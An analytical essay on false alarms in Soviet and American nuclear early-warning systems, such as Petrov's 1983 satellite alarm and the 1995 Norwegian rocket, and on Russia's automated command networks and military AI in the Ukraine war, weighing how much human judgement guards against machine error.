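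Past cases of officers who doubted a machine are an imperfect guide to how someone alone in a bunker would act after nuclear explosions. Podvig mentions an erroneous preliminary command that only one missile division carried out, because the others recognised the mistake. The case shows that trained people do not always follow a procedure, but those officers were working in peacetime and had working lines to their superiors. Someone in the bunker would find it harder to work out that the signal was wrong.

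Requiring an officer to turn the key also protects against some equipment faults, even if the crew always obeys orders. In the automatic version, a short circuit between the red light and the key could send the launch order even if the sensors had detected nothing. The same short circuit would have no effect if a person had to turn the key and the equipment could not bypass the crew.

Yarynich also valued the officers because he thought they might refuse to fire even after a real attack, since there would be no point if half the world had already been destroyed. He called their post a "last layer of sanity". Such a refusal would be a failure by the standards of deterrence, which depends on an enemy expecting retaliation, but it could save the people in the places targeted. Podvig treats the officer mainly as a check on whether the conditions for launch have been met, and overlooks that the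 officer might know they have been met and still decide not to launch.

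## What happened when the machines were wrong?

Nobody in a reserve command post has ever had to decide whether to retaliate for a nuclear attack, so the evidence of how officers respond when a machine is wrong comes from peacetime. The main cases are a satellite alarm in September 1983, a research rocket that Russian radar detected in January 1995, and an alert order that Soviet equipment sent to the rocket forces by mistake in the mid-1970s.

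### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded at Serpukhov-15, the control station for the Oko warning satellites. The computer had registered a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it registered four more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". Podvig writes that the alarm went automatically to the early-warning army's command post and apparently on to the General Staff. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) finds some support for this in the later account of the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, which suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

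Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was looking at the American missile fields at a shallow angle. Just as the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, where it would have looked like a missile's exhaust. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted one launch after another. The designers had chosen the shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but light from high clouds passes through much less of the atmosphere.

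They call this explanation a guess, but other evidence fits it. According to a 1993 memoir by General Yuri Votintsev that Podvig cites, a Soviet commission reported to the defence minister that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same fields from a second angle. A semi-official Russian history published in 2003 dates the alarm to July 1983, when the equinox could not have caused it. Podvig thinks July may be a mistake, and the close alignment with the sun on 26 September is a good reason to agree.

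Procedure required Petrov's centre to check the alarm and send its assessment to the early-warning army. According to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post on a mezzanine above the control room. He remembered that his legs felt like cotton, but he ordered them over an intercom to sit down and work.

The crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault, which was a reason to believe the alarm. But the operators watching the satellite picture could not see a launch. Petrov reported to the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

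He gave several reasons. He did not expect a surprise attack, even in such a tense year, and he thought a real one would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the new system was unreliable. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, adds that ground radars had not confirmed the launches even minutes later. This was a weaker reason than it seems, because Soviet radars could not have detected warheads from Montana until about 15 minutes after launch.

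Petrov was also unusually well prepared to doubt the computer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that wrote the system's combat algorithms, and he spent most of his time adjusting its software. He worked regular shifts in the control room to keep up with the system. An officer trained only to operate the equipment might have given more weight to the technical check, which found no fault.

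The inquiry embarrassed the system's builders, and the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the chief designer, according to the same Russian history. Petrov believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat because blaming him was easier than admitting that the armed forces had rushed a flawed system into service.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the familiar version, only Petrov's report kept the alarm from leading to nuclear war. RFE/RL writes that his orders were to pass the warning up a chain of command that would then have approved a counterstrike. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig argues that this version wrongly assumes the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning.

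By his account, many steps lay between Petrov's centre and a launch. Officers at three higher command posts would have had to accept the alarm. The political and military leaders would then have had to agree to send the preliminary command, which connects the launch system but fires nothing. After that, they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory that would not have occurred.

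In 2022 Podvig was certain that someone at the higher posts would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called it likely. The officers at those posts would all have started from the same satellite data, so their judgments would not have been independent. Podvig admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had said nothing or had confirmed the attack.

Bruce Blair, by contrast, thought that leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. The 2001 chapter that treats launch on warning as a main Soviet option would support his view. According to the same chapter, however, a full "missile attack" signal normally required radars to confirm what the satellites had detected. The radars had nothing to detect, so on either account the error would probably have been discovered within about 15 minutes.

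Petrov shortened a false alarm when Soviet leaders were already nervous, and he could not know how his superiors would react. He probably did not prevent a nuclear war. Podvig thinks Petrov deserves the praise, and notes that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres on a course towards the North Pole, which brought it into view of the early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. According to the former diplomat Nikolai Sokov, whose account appears in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and issued a warning.

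Several Russian writers in the same collection compare the 1995 rocket's path with that of an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. The Russian military had considered that the United States might begin an attack by exploding one warhead at high altitude to blind the radars. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have been less reassuring in 1995, because an attack of this kind would begin with a single missile.

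Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994, its foreign ministry wrote to embassies in Oslo that three rockets would fly between 15 January and 10 February, on any day between 5 a.m. and noon. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005) reproduces the letter. The ministry named the Black Brant, described its four stages and gave an impact area for the last stage centred less than 500 kilometres from the pole. The rocket left at about 7:24 local time, within the announced period.

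The letter of warning may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Podvig suggested in 2005 that officials might instead have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket was much larger than any of the 600 or more Norway had launched from the site before. The ministry had not pointed this out. By 2025, he thought it most likely that the radar operators had never received the letter. Norway changed its notification procedure after the launch.

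The officers at the radar quickly decided that the rocket was harmless. One told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, so nobody needed to take extraordinary action. Sokov reported that the alert did not reach the launch crews at missile bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, gives a more alarming account, in which Russia immediately put its strategic forces on high alert and gave briefcases to President Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

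### Did Yeltsin use the briefcase?

The day after the launch, Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, spoken to the defence minister and the generals, and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. Sokov also wrote that the system activated automatically all the way up to the president's briefcase.

Podvig doubts it. He has found no knowledgeable, disinterested source who confirms that the terminals were working that day. He cites a 2014 letter from Blair as evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, he said that the alarm probably reached the early-warning army's command centre but was very unlikely to have reached the president.

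Yeltsin had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power, and *Kommersant*, a Moscow newspaper, suggested within two days that he was using the rocket to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. *Izvestia* later reported that the incident also gave the officers who ran missile defence a chance to impress the president and delay a takeover by the Strategic Rocket Forces. The first news reports were unreliable as well. On the day of the launch, the Interfax agency reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down. The region had no missile defences, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

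No public record settles the question. Yeltsin is the only participant on record, and he was self-interested. Sokov had left the foreign ministry in 1992, so he did not see the events from inside the government. Podvig understands the procedure better than either, but part of his case rests on a private letter and unnamed sources. A staged demonstration is more plausible, though the evidence for it is thin.

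Whether the leaders talked over the secure network matters less to how dangerous the incident was than most accounts assume. Even if they did, the most they could have done under standard procedure was to send the preliminary command, and nobody claims that they sent it. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", while Podvig rated it three out of ten.

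### The order that one division obeyed

The error in the rocket forces is the least documented of the three. This account comes from Podvig's summary of Valery Yarynich's description in his 2003 book. In the mid-1970s a technical fault generated an order to go on combat alert and sent it to about thirty command centres, including the central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces and the posts of its armies and divisions. One division put its unit on alert, while the rest recognised the mistake and did nothing.

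Neither the year nor the division's name is publicly known. Goldmanis blames a false order on Signal-M, the automated network of the 1970s. If he means the same incident, the date fits.

Yarynich called the order a "preliminary command", meaning only that it raised the alert level. It did not connect the launch system or authorize anyone to fire. The term, which Podvig repeated in September 2026, suggests something much closer to war than what happened. Podvig does not count the incident as a true accident.

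Only the division that obeyed the order followed the rules. Podvig does not explain how the others knew the order was false, but they presumably saw no crisis that would justify it. If the order had been genuine, the same doubts would have left nearly the whole force unprepared. A planner who wanted orders carried out without delay could have seen the episode as a serious failure of discipline.

| | Satellite alarm | Norwegian rocket | Alert order |
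|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 September 1983 | 25 January 1995 | Mid-1970s |
| What went wrong | Software probably mistook sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust | Operators did not expect a rocket of that size | A technical fault generated an order |
| What the equipment reported | Five missiles from the United States | One missile, similar to a Trident | An order to go on combat alert |
| What procedure required | Check the alarm and send an assessment | Track the object and assess the threat | Put the unit on alert |
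| What people did | Petrov reported a false alarm | Officers judged the rocket harmless within minutes | One division obeyed and the rest did not |
| Furthest step reached | Alarm apparently reached the General Staff | Disputed: an army command centre or the president's briefcase | One division on alert |

### Did planners try to design out doubt?

Policy writers often treat such incidents as lessons in human judgement. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022), for example, uses the alarms of 1983 and 1995 as case studies. The argument for human judgement is stronger when Soviet planners' aims are considered. They distrusted people who were slow, hesitant or disobedient, and built machines to limit the harm they could do. But when the machines were wrong, hesitation and disobedience kept the errors from spreading.

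The design of Oko offers some evidence for this. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reports that Oko's designers were particularly proud of having computers rather than people assess the data. The alarm also went up the chain of command without waiting for Petrov, so he could not have stopped it even if he had been certain it was false.

But the argument overstates how far the planners had tried to remove doubt. The designers gave operators the satellite picture, and the procedure called for an assessment from Petrov's centre, so he was doing his job when he reported a false alarm. The radar officers in 1995 were also doing theirs. Only the commanders who ignored the alert order went against procedure.

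People also caused some of the errors. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official visited a radar site in the Far East, and the commander, without telling his superiors, ran the combat computer in training mode to show the official how it worked. According to Podvig, the exercise data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command post, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. In March 1979, operators were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and the system processed it as real. Neither alarm set off the procedure for retaliation.

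Dismissing an alarm is also safer in peacetime than in a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system detects every real attack and also produces one convincing false alarm a year. If the chance of a surprise attack in a calm year is 1 in 1,000, an officer who dismisses an alarm will be right about 999 times in 1,000. In a month of crisis with a 5 percent chance of attack, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 38 percent. Petrov's reasoning was sound that night, but an officer who reasoned the same way in October 1962 would have taken a much larger risk.

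### Survivors' stories

These stories also come from a world in which no nuclear war took place. Suppose a country has ten false alarms, each with a one in ten chance of ending in war. It has about a 35 percent chance of avoiding war every time, and if it does, its historians will have ten examples of sensible officers. That record would look reassuring even though the system was very dangerous.

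This objection is weaker if Podvig is right about Soviet procedure. In a system that waits for explosions before retaliating, an officer can believe a false alarm without causing a war, and others can learn of his mistake. So it makes sense to look for cases where people went along with a machine that was wrong. The division that obeyed the alert order is one, and the best documented is American.

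### People who act automatically

In 1980 the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, tested their lines to other command centres by constantly sending a message that gave the number of incoming missiles. Then a 47-cent computer chip began putting the figure 2 into the message at random. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents and a report to the Senate to reconstruct what followed.

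At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes NORAD, which received data from all the sensors, reported that it had detected nothing. At 2:37 a display at the Pentagon began showing missiles too, and at one point it showed 220 as having already landed.

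According to the Senate report, by this time everyone at the command posts was convinced the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the alarm to a higher level at 2:49, and two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The incident lasted more than half an hour. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers appeared again, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their aircraft.

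Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers disbelieved the display and had radar and satellite data that contradicted it, yet they kept following their checklists. None of the checklists covered what to do when nobody trusted the machine. He also blames the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. Planners who expect this will write rules for reacting to an attack, and their officers will learn to think the same way.

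The American case is partly reassuring. On 28 May the same fault had shown thousands of missiles on two displays for about six seconds, and the officers on duty dismissed them. The steps taken in June were reversible, and nobody came close to launching. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that after these failures, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would contain them. He was right about the outcome, though on 3 June the officers relied more on routine than on judgement.

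Tiredness makes it harder to depart from a routine. The Russian journalist Oleg Falichev, quoted by the American Nuclear Museum, wrote that officers on alert duty were sometimes so exhausted by the end of a shift that they could not feel their hands or feet.

### The automation that worries Podvig

Podvig thinks people debating the Dead Hand are looking for danger in the wrong place. He worries most about the assessment of early-warning data in both the Russian and American systems, and about the issuing of the preliminary command in the Russian one. He writes that these steps are "already automated", and that people who carry them out automatically may add no protection.

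This claim is too strong for the preliminary command, at least as he describes it. A machine connects the leaders and transmits their decision, but they still have to agree. His point holds better for the assessment. The leaders on the call cannot examine the satellites themselves. They see an alarm that a computer has already graded, and they have a few minutes to disagree with it.

His worry about the preliminary command also seems to conflict with his reassurance that it fires nothing. Both make sense if a reserve command post can retaliate automatically, as Khalin says it now can. The preliminary command could then be the last human decision before a launch. If leaders sent it because of a false alarm, they would be relying on sensors and communication checks to prevent a war, with no officer in the bunker to question the results.

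More advanced software could make an alarm harder to question. Podvig asks readers of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces to imagine the officers of June 1980 looking at an AI-generated assessment instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD would not have helped if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. An officer given only that conclusion would also have no other evidence to compare it with, such as the picture Petrov had.

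The Soviet plan to wait for explosions before retaliating gave further protection, because their absence would expose a false alarm even if everyone had believed it. Podvig writes that actually moving to launch on warning, which Russian doctrine has allowed since 2020, would definitely make false alarms more dangerous. Leaders would then have to act before any explosions, the only evidence of an attack that a software fault cannot imitate.

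## What has Russia automated since 1991, and has it worked in war?

The war in Ukraine has tested Russia's conventional command systems every day since February 2022, while its nuclear command systems remain untested in war. Russia bought computers for conventional command, from the defence ministry in Moscow down to the infantry squad, while it was rebuilding its nuclear command post in the Urals. The most ambitious of these projects for frontline units did badly in the war, but small programs that help drone and gun crews hit the same target did much better.

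Russia began this work with a paper-based command system. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) reports that in the early 2000s the armed forces could not send digital messages through their chain of command. According to the Bulgarian commentary site Pogled.info, the late Soviet field network Manevr practically disappeared after 1991, along with much of the military electronics industry.

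The war with Georgia in August 2008 convinced the General Staff that its command and communications were ineffective. In the reforms that followed, it cut the stages an order passed through from 16 to five, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making*. If each stage took four minutes, as Lisovskiy estimated for a staff in 1962, this would cut the delay from 64 minutes to 20 without any new computers.

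### The national centre

In December 2014 the defence ministry opened the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow. It connects the political leaders, the ministry and the General Staff with the joint strategic commands, which are the regional headquarters that control Russian forces in wartime. McDermott and Bartles expected the links to reach down to army headquarters by about 2027.

They mostly report whom the centre connects and say less about what its machines calculate. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute, lists three tasks that Russian military writers want a national command network as a whole to perform. The network should collect and display information, receive and pass on orders and targeting instructions, and record events as they unfold, all of which a machine can do without choosing anything.

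The reforms formally transferred operational control of most forces from the General Staff to the regional commanders, leaving it only a few, such as the Strategic Rocket Forces and the airborne troops. But senior leaders in Moscow stayed closely involved in operations. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said in 2017 that he reported to the defence minister on the war in Syria every morning and evening, and that President Putin set the objectives and followed the fighting in each sector. A centre that shows events in real time makes this kind of supervision easier.

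Russia found it harder to connect its military services than to connect its leaders. In 2016 Major General Fedotov of the General Staff Academy complained that the services and branches still had separate chains of command, designed for an earlier kind of war. In 2017 two Russian specialists, Oleynikov and Chusov, wrote that NATO had a single document setting out how its systems should exchange data, while Russia apparently had none and was not writing one. They warned that the armed forces could lose command and control in a war between networked armies. In 1970 Marshal Zakharov had made much the same complaint about incompatible computers.

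### YeSU-TZ and its relatives

In 2000 Putin ordered the defence industry to develop YeSU-TZ, a unified command system for brigades and the units below them. A group of companies led by the Sozvezdiye concern did the work.

According to McDermott and Bartles, drones, satellites and other reconnaissance systems supply such a network with information about the enemy. Subordinate units enter their losses, the condition of their equipment, their ammunition and fuel stocks, and even their soldiers' morale. The software adds up the figures and sends them to higher headquarters. Commanders see both sides' positions on a map in near real time, using a tablet in a platoon or squad and a laptop in a company or larger unit.

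The evidence that the system advises commanders is much weaker than the evidence for its map and reporting. McDermott and Bartles write that Russian systems play out possible courses of action, suggest improvements and send out the finished orders. But in June 2012 General Chirkin, who commanded the ground forces, still described software that gives commanders "intellectual support" as a promising direction for the future. McDermott and Bartles take their detailed account of how a computer might do the planning from a Russian military blogger, who thought in 2012 that the idea was feasible but that YeSU-TZ could not yet do it.

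Soldiers who tested the system in 2010 complained that its displays were too detailed to use easily, and officials worried publicly about whether it would survive in combat. After the Kavkaz 2012 exercise, a report to the General Staff listed more than 200 flaws and blamed 160 of them on human error. The ministry responded sensibly by training more people, but some of those errors were probably design faults, since soldiers had already found the displays hard to use.

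The General Staff wanted to cancel the contract, but the senior official Dmitry Rogozin won the companies more time. The defence ministry then judged the trials in the Kavkaz 2016 exercise a success. The price remained a problem, at about 8 billion roubles (then $123 million) per brigade. Factories could equip three brigades a year, so equipping 40 would take more than 13 years and cost 320 billion roubles.

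The airborne troops had their own system, Andromeda-D, which predated YeSU-TZ and was probably a model for it. Akatsiya-M serves the ground forces' 12 armies and four corps, the level above the brigade, and is meant to work with the national centre in Moscow. Viktor Murakhovskiy, the editor of a Russian arms magazine, pointed out that paratroopers sometimes fight beside tanks and motorised infantry, so their commanders need the same information whichever system they have. McDermott and Bartles expected the systems to work together properly only between 2025 and 2030.

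### Calculation and set templates

The Russian army had reason to think computers would suit its planning, which already followed fixed steps. In an American headquarters, the staff prepares several plans and the commander picks one. A Russian commander makes the plan himself, usually by choosing from well-rehearsed manoeuvres in the official combat regulations and adjusting them for the ground and the enemy. His small staff then checks the numbers, including the correlation of forces, and changes the plan until the calculated chance of success is high enough.

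Staffs long did these calculations with nomograms, printed charts on which an officer lays a ruler across two known values and reads off a third. Programs have since replaced many of the charts. According to McDermott and Bartles, a brigade's operations section now needs three hours to plan supply and maintenance for a battle, which used to take up to a day. Russian planners thought the most advanced foreign armies needed eight hours to produce a battle plan, and aimed to produce one in under six.

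The templates apply mainly to battalions and smaller units. Russian theorists reject them for larger operations, and Gerasimov likes to quote the Soviet strategist Alexander Svechin's view that every war needs its own logic. Anureyev and Khabarov made a similar distinction in 1968.

Western armies try to practise *mission command*, in which a superior explains the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it. For example, a NATO brigade commander might tell a battalion to keep the enemy off a road, and suggest capturing a village beside it. If the village is full of tanks and the radio has failed, the battalion commander can block the road somewhere else. A Russian commander is more likely to order the capture of the village and state exactly what counts as success. His subordinate can start sooner, because he has practised the attack, but has less freedom to change the plan.

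McDermott and Bartles think the Russian method is faster in a war of rapid movement. In 2020, before the full invasion of Ukraine, they also saw a weakness in it: Russian commanders tend to wait for enough information before they start planning, so jamming that cuts off the information would hurt them more than their Western counterparts. McDermott and Bartles draw their evidence of this habit partly from Western officers who worked with Russians on peacekeeping missions in the Balkans, and some of it was almost 20 years old when they wrote.

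### What units used in Ukraine

YeSU-TZ performed worse in war than in exercises. CSIS cites reports from the field of unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to electronic warfare such as jamming. Its study draws on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups used by engineers and volunteers. These sources are useful for learning which tools soldiers talked about, but they cannot show how many brigades had YeSU-TZ or how often it broke down. CSIS does not assess how Andromeda-D or Akatsiya-M performed in combat.

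Soldiers filled the gap with civilian software. They used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and artillery positions on offline maps. They used Discord, a chat service for gamers, for voice calls and live drone video. Both avoided the faults of a large military project because they already worked and soldiers could learn them quickly.

They were also insecure. In early 2025 someone circulated a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware that copied users' locations, contacts and files. The Russian authorities had banned Discord in 2024, which cut off their own drone crews, though many kept using it through software that hides a user's location. A headquarters that relies on a foreign company's servers can lose its communications if an enemy attacks, the company withdraws the service or, as with Discord, its own government bans it.

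The most successful replacement was Glaz/Groza, which an unknown developer seems to have created in 2023. Glaz ("eye") runs on the drone operator's controller, and Groza ("thunderstorm") runs on a tablet or laptop. CSIS describes how they work together:

1. The drone operator places a crosshair on the target and marks it with one click.
2. Glaz calculates the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to Groza.
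3. Groza uses stored firing tables to work out the range, direction and elevation for the gun.
4. An officer sends these figures to the gun crew, which fires.
5. The operator moves the crosshair to where the shell landed, and Groza calculates the correction.

CSIS writes that this cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes. The claim is plausible because the program replaces voice reports and hand calculations. The faster strikes depend on working links, since a jammed drone cannot send coordinates. Later versions of Groza let units reserve radio frequencies because Russian jammers regularly interfered with Russian drones.

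By August 2025, drone units, artillery batteries and scouts were using Glaz/Groza fairly widely, and military schools had added it to their courses. Glaz/Groza is automated in the strict sense, meaning that people still choose the target and pass on the firing data.

Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, claimed that drones carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions and struck about 300 targets a day. He had an interest in making his branch look important, but the figures help explain why the ministry began to care more about managing drones than about finishing one network for the whole army. Yet Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that Russia still had no full system for managing drones and was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, whose Delta network shows units a shared map and helps them control drones.

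### Svod

In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced another attempt at a common network, called Svod. CSIS could not tell whether it was a new design or a reworking of earlier projects such as YeSU-TZ.

The army began trials that autumn with its "Centre" grouping, one of the six large forces fighting Ukraine. In December, Belousov declared them successful, and www1.ru (2025) reported that all the groupings would get Svod by September 2026. In July 2026 the "Centre" commander, Major General Konstantin Nechayev, told Belousov that Svod had made it possible to set up "automated" strikes on the enemy. According to the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, he added that every unit using the system spoke of it only positively, but a report to a minister that contains no complaints is weak evidence about new software.

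The most informative official account is more modest. On 24 November 2026 Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, told *Kommersant* that all six groupings had been using Svod's services "to one extent or another" in September. That wording would cover a grouping with a few connected headquarters as well as one in which every platoon had a tablet. He considered the minister's order fulfilled, but said the army still had to add users, train instructors and extend the system to more levels of command.

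Shcherbinin also insisted that Svod is not an automated command system. Such a system has to carry legally binding combat orders, so it must guarantee delivery and confirm receipt. Svod collects data from radars and other sensors and shows it on a map. According to TASS's *Russia’s Svod system keeps troops informed*, when a target appears, the commander decides which weapon to use. Shcherbinin said this limited role was deliberate, though he thought Svod might one day develop into a full command system.

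Nechayev's claim of "automated" strikes is compatible with Shcherbinin's denial if Nechayev meant that machines now pass target data between units. Or he may have exaggerated what his troops could do. Either way, Russia has set itself an easier task than the one it gave the developers of YeSU-TZ.

Foreign analysts largely agree about what Svod does. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, published by NATO C2COE, a NATO-affiliated centre that studies command, concludes from open reports that Svod mainly filters data and ranks targets. The paper predicts that Russian units will direct fire faster where their connections hold, but could quickly lose that advantage under jamming if the system depends on central servers or satellite links. The paper cites CSIS, so its findings are not fully independent of CSIS's.

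Some Russian commentators who support the war have similar doubts. The war correspondent Alexander Kots considers Svod proven in battle, but Mail.ru reports that he listed jamming, cyberattacks, poor data, imported components and slow learning by soldiers among its risks. The military website Topwar warned that every unshielded device on the network emits signals that Ukrainian electronic warfare units can detect.

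| System | Users | Purpose | Evidence of use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akatsiya-M | Armies and corps | Connect headquarters across the services | CSIS does not assess it |
| Andromeda-D | Airborne troops | Command from division or brigade to squad | CSIS does not assess it |
| YeSU-TZ | Brigades and below | Command from brigade to squad | Field reports of failing links, cited by CSIS |
| Glaz/Groza | Drone and artillery units | Turn drone video into firing data | Fairly widespread by August 2025, according to CSIS |
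| Svod | Platoons and upwards | Share a map and data about targets | Some use in all six groupings, according to the ministry |

The claims that Svod has made Russian forces more effective come from the ministry, its officers and sympathetic reporters. CSIS suggests judging Svod by whether Russian units start to make decisions faster and hit targets sooner after finding them, rather than by announcements. Even such improvements would be hard to credit to Svod, because Glaz/Groza was already speeding up artillery fire before Svod arrived.

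### Artificial intelligence and human control

Russian military writers want artificial intelligence to forecast battles. According to CSIS, the software they propose would predict how far and how fast an attack would advance and what losses to expect, then suggest alternatives to the commander, who would still decide. The ambition is the same as in the 1960s, with newer methods, and it has a similar weakness because forecasts depend on the numbers that units report and on how well past battles predict the next one.

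The technology is much more advanced at recognising images than at handling text. On a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (equipment proven in use), Russian specialists rate their image and sensor software between 6 and 9 and their text software between 1 and 3. Yet staffs badly need help with text. When planning and running operations, commanders spend more than 55 percent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Soviet staff officers carried a similar burden in 1968.

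In July 2026, according to Interfax, Shcherbinin said that command bodies were actively using a reference and advice system based on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. CSIS had earlier found no operational use of text software certified for secure military work. The ministry may have approved a program since then, or Shcherbinin may have meant an office assistant that isn't used to run battles, which better fits his phrase "everyday activity."

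In his November interview, Shcherbinin said that the ministry was introducing AI systems to analyse the situation and support command, and that some were already in combat trials. *Kommersant* reports that such systems can recommend which targets to hit and which weapons to use, based on speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin did not name the systems or units, or give any results, so this is still only a claim.

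The ministry is also collecting data to train more software. TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs* quotes Shcherbinin as saying that Svod stores everything it receives and produces. CSIS describes a separate database of drone video, with each recording labeled with the operator's personal number. Its evidence is a ministry video from August 2025, which it thinks was probably partly propaganda.

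Shcherbinin told *Kommersant* that decisions and combat orders remain "the commander's prerogative". His assurance covers Svod, which shows information on a map, but not what a drone may do after launch. According to the defence news site VPK.name, Belousov said in July 2026 that the main thing was for drones to process data on board, and that engineers were already solving the technical problems.

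CSIS reports that Russian software already supports automatic target recognition and guidance in attack drones. If an operator chooses a tank and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, only the guidance is automatic. The lecturers of 1968 accepted that arrangement for anti-aircraft missiles. If the operator only sends the drone into an area and the software picks the tank, the decision to attack that tank is automatic too, though a commander could still truthfully say that he had given the order.

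An officer can also approve a machine's suggestion without really judging it. As an invented example, suppose software recommends 300 targets a day to ten officers, who each have one hour a day to review them. That leaves two minutes per target. If the software recommends 3,000, each target gets 12 seconds, and the officers will mostly be approving targets they haven't had time to judge.

### Machines, false reports or centralisation?

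YeSU-TZ failed partly because it lost its data links under jamming, a technical fault that its users did not cause. But CSIS thinks the deeper problem was how Russia built it. State institutes used to making missiles and electronic warfare equipment were slow to write and revise software. They collected requirements on paper questionnaires, and several organisations shared responsibility for the data without clear rules about who owned it.

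The success of Glaz/Groza supports this explanation. Its developers worked in the same country during the same war, and soldiers were using their program within about a year. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Glaz/Groza's developers had to solve one problem for a few kinds of user, while YeSU-TZ had to serve a whole brigade. Even so, the ministry seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Kommersant's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* ("The Defence Ministry will take on IT development critical to the army") reports that the ministry now wants to write its most important software itself. It previously left all such work to the defence industry.

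False reporting is a separate problem, and better machines can solve only part of it. *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, by the American Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes the clearest recent case. The Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets reported in March 2026 that the command of Russia's 29th army had investigated its 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade and found that the brigade had exaggerated how much ground it held. ISW thinks the brigade did so to make up for heavy casualties and lost territory. The account comes from the Ukrainian side, though in it a Russian headquarters did catch the false reports.

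Automation can remove the exaggeration that staffs add as a report moves up the chain of command, but it cannot correct a false figure entered at the start. Suppose a battalion advances 10 kilometres, and the battalion, brigade, army and grouping each add 10 percent before reporting upwards. The figure reaching Moscow will be 14.6 kilometres. If a network sends the battalion's report straight to Moscow, the figure falls to 11, which still includes the battalion's own 10 percent.

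Drone video makes lying harder, but soldiers can stage it. An article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites military bloggers who say some officers send a few men forward to plant flags, then film the place from a drone as if the assault had succeeded. The repost is a poor source, but it illustrates how a shared map could spread a false claim faster and make it look more convincing.

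Public exaggeration by leaders is weaker evidence of this problem, because they may know the truth and be lying to foreigners. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* reports that Belousov told a ministry board meeting that Russian forces had captured Siversk and Pokrovsk, though ISW had seen no confirmation. He may have believed false reports from below. But ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026) argues that the high command exaggerates its gains on purpose, to persuade Ukraine and the West to give in.

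*Военен AI* ("Military AI"), in the Bulgarian newspaper *Trud*, summarises a *Forbes* article that presents centralisation as the main cause of Russia's slow progress. According to the article, frontline officers cannot make the tactical decisions they need to win individual battles. Many lack experience, and the army expects them to carry out their orders even when their superiors misunderstand the situation. This agrees with what McDermott and Bartles wrote about Russian planning before the invasion. Neither account measures how much centralisation harmed the army compared with Ukrainian drones, minefields or shortages of trained men.

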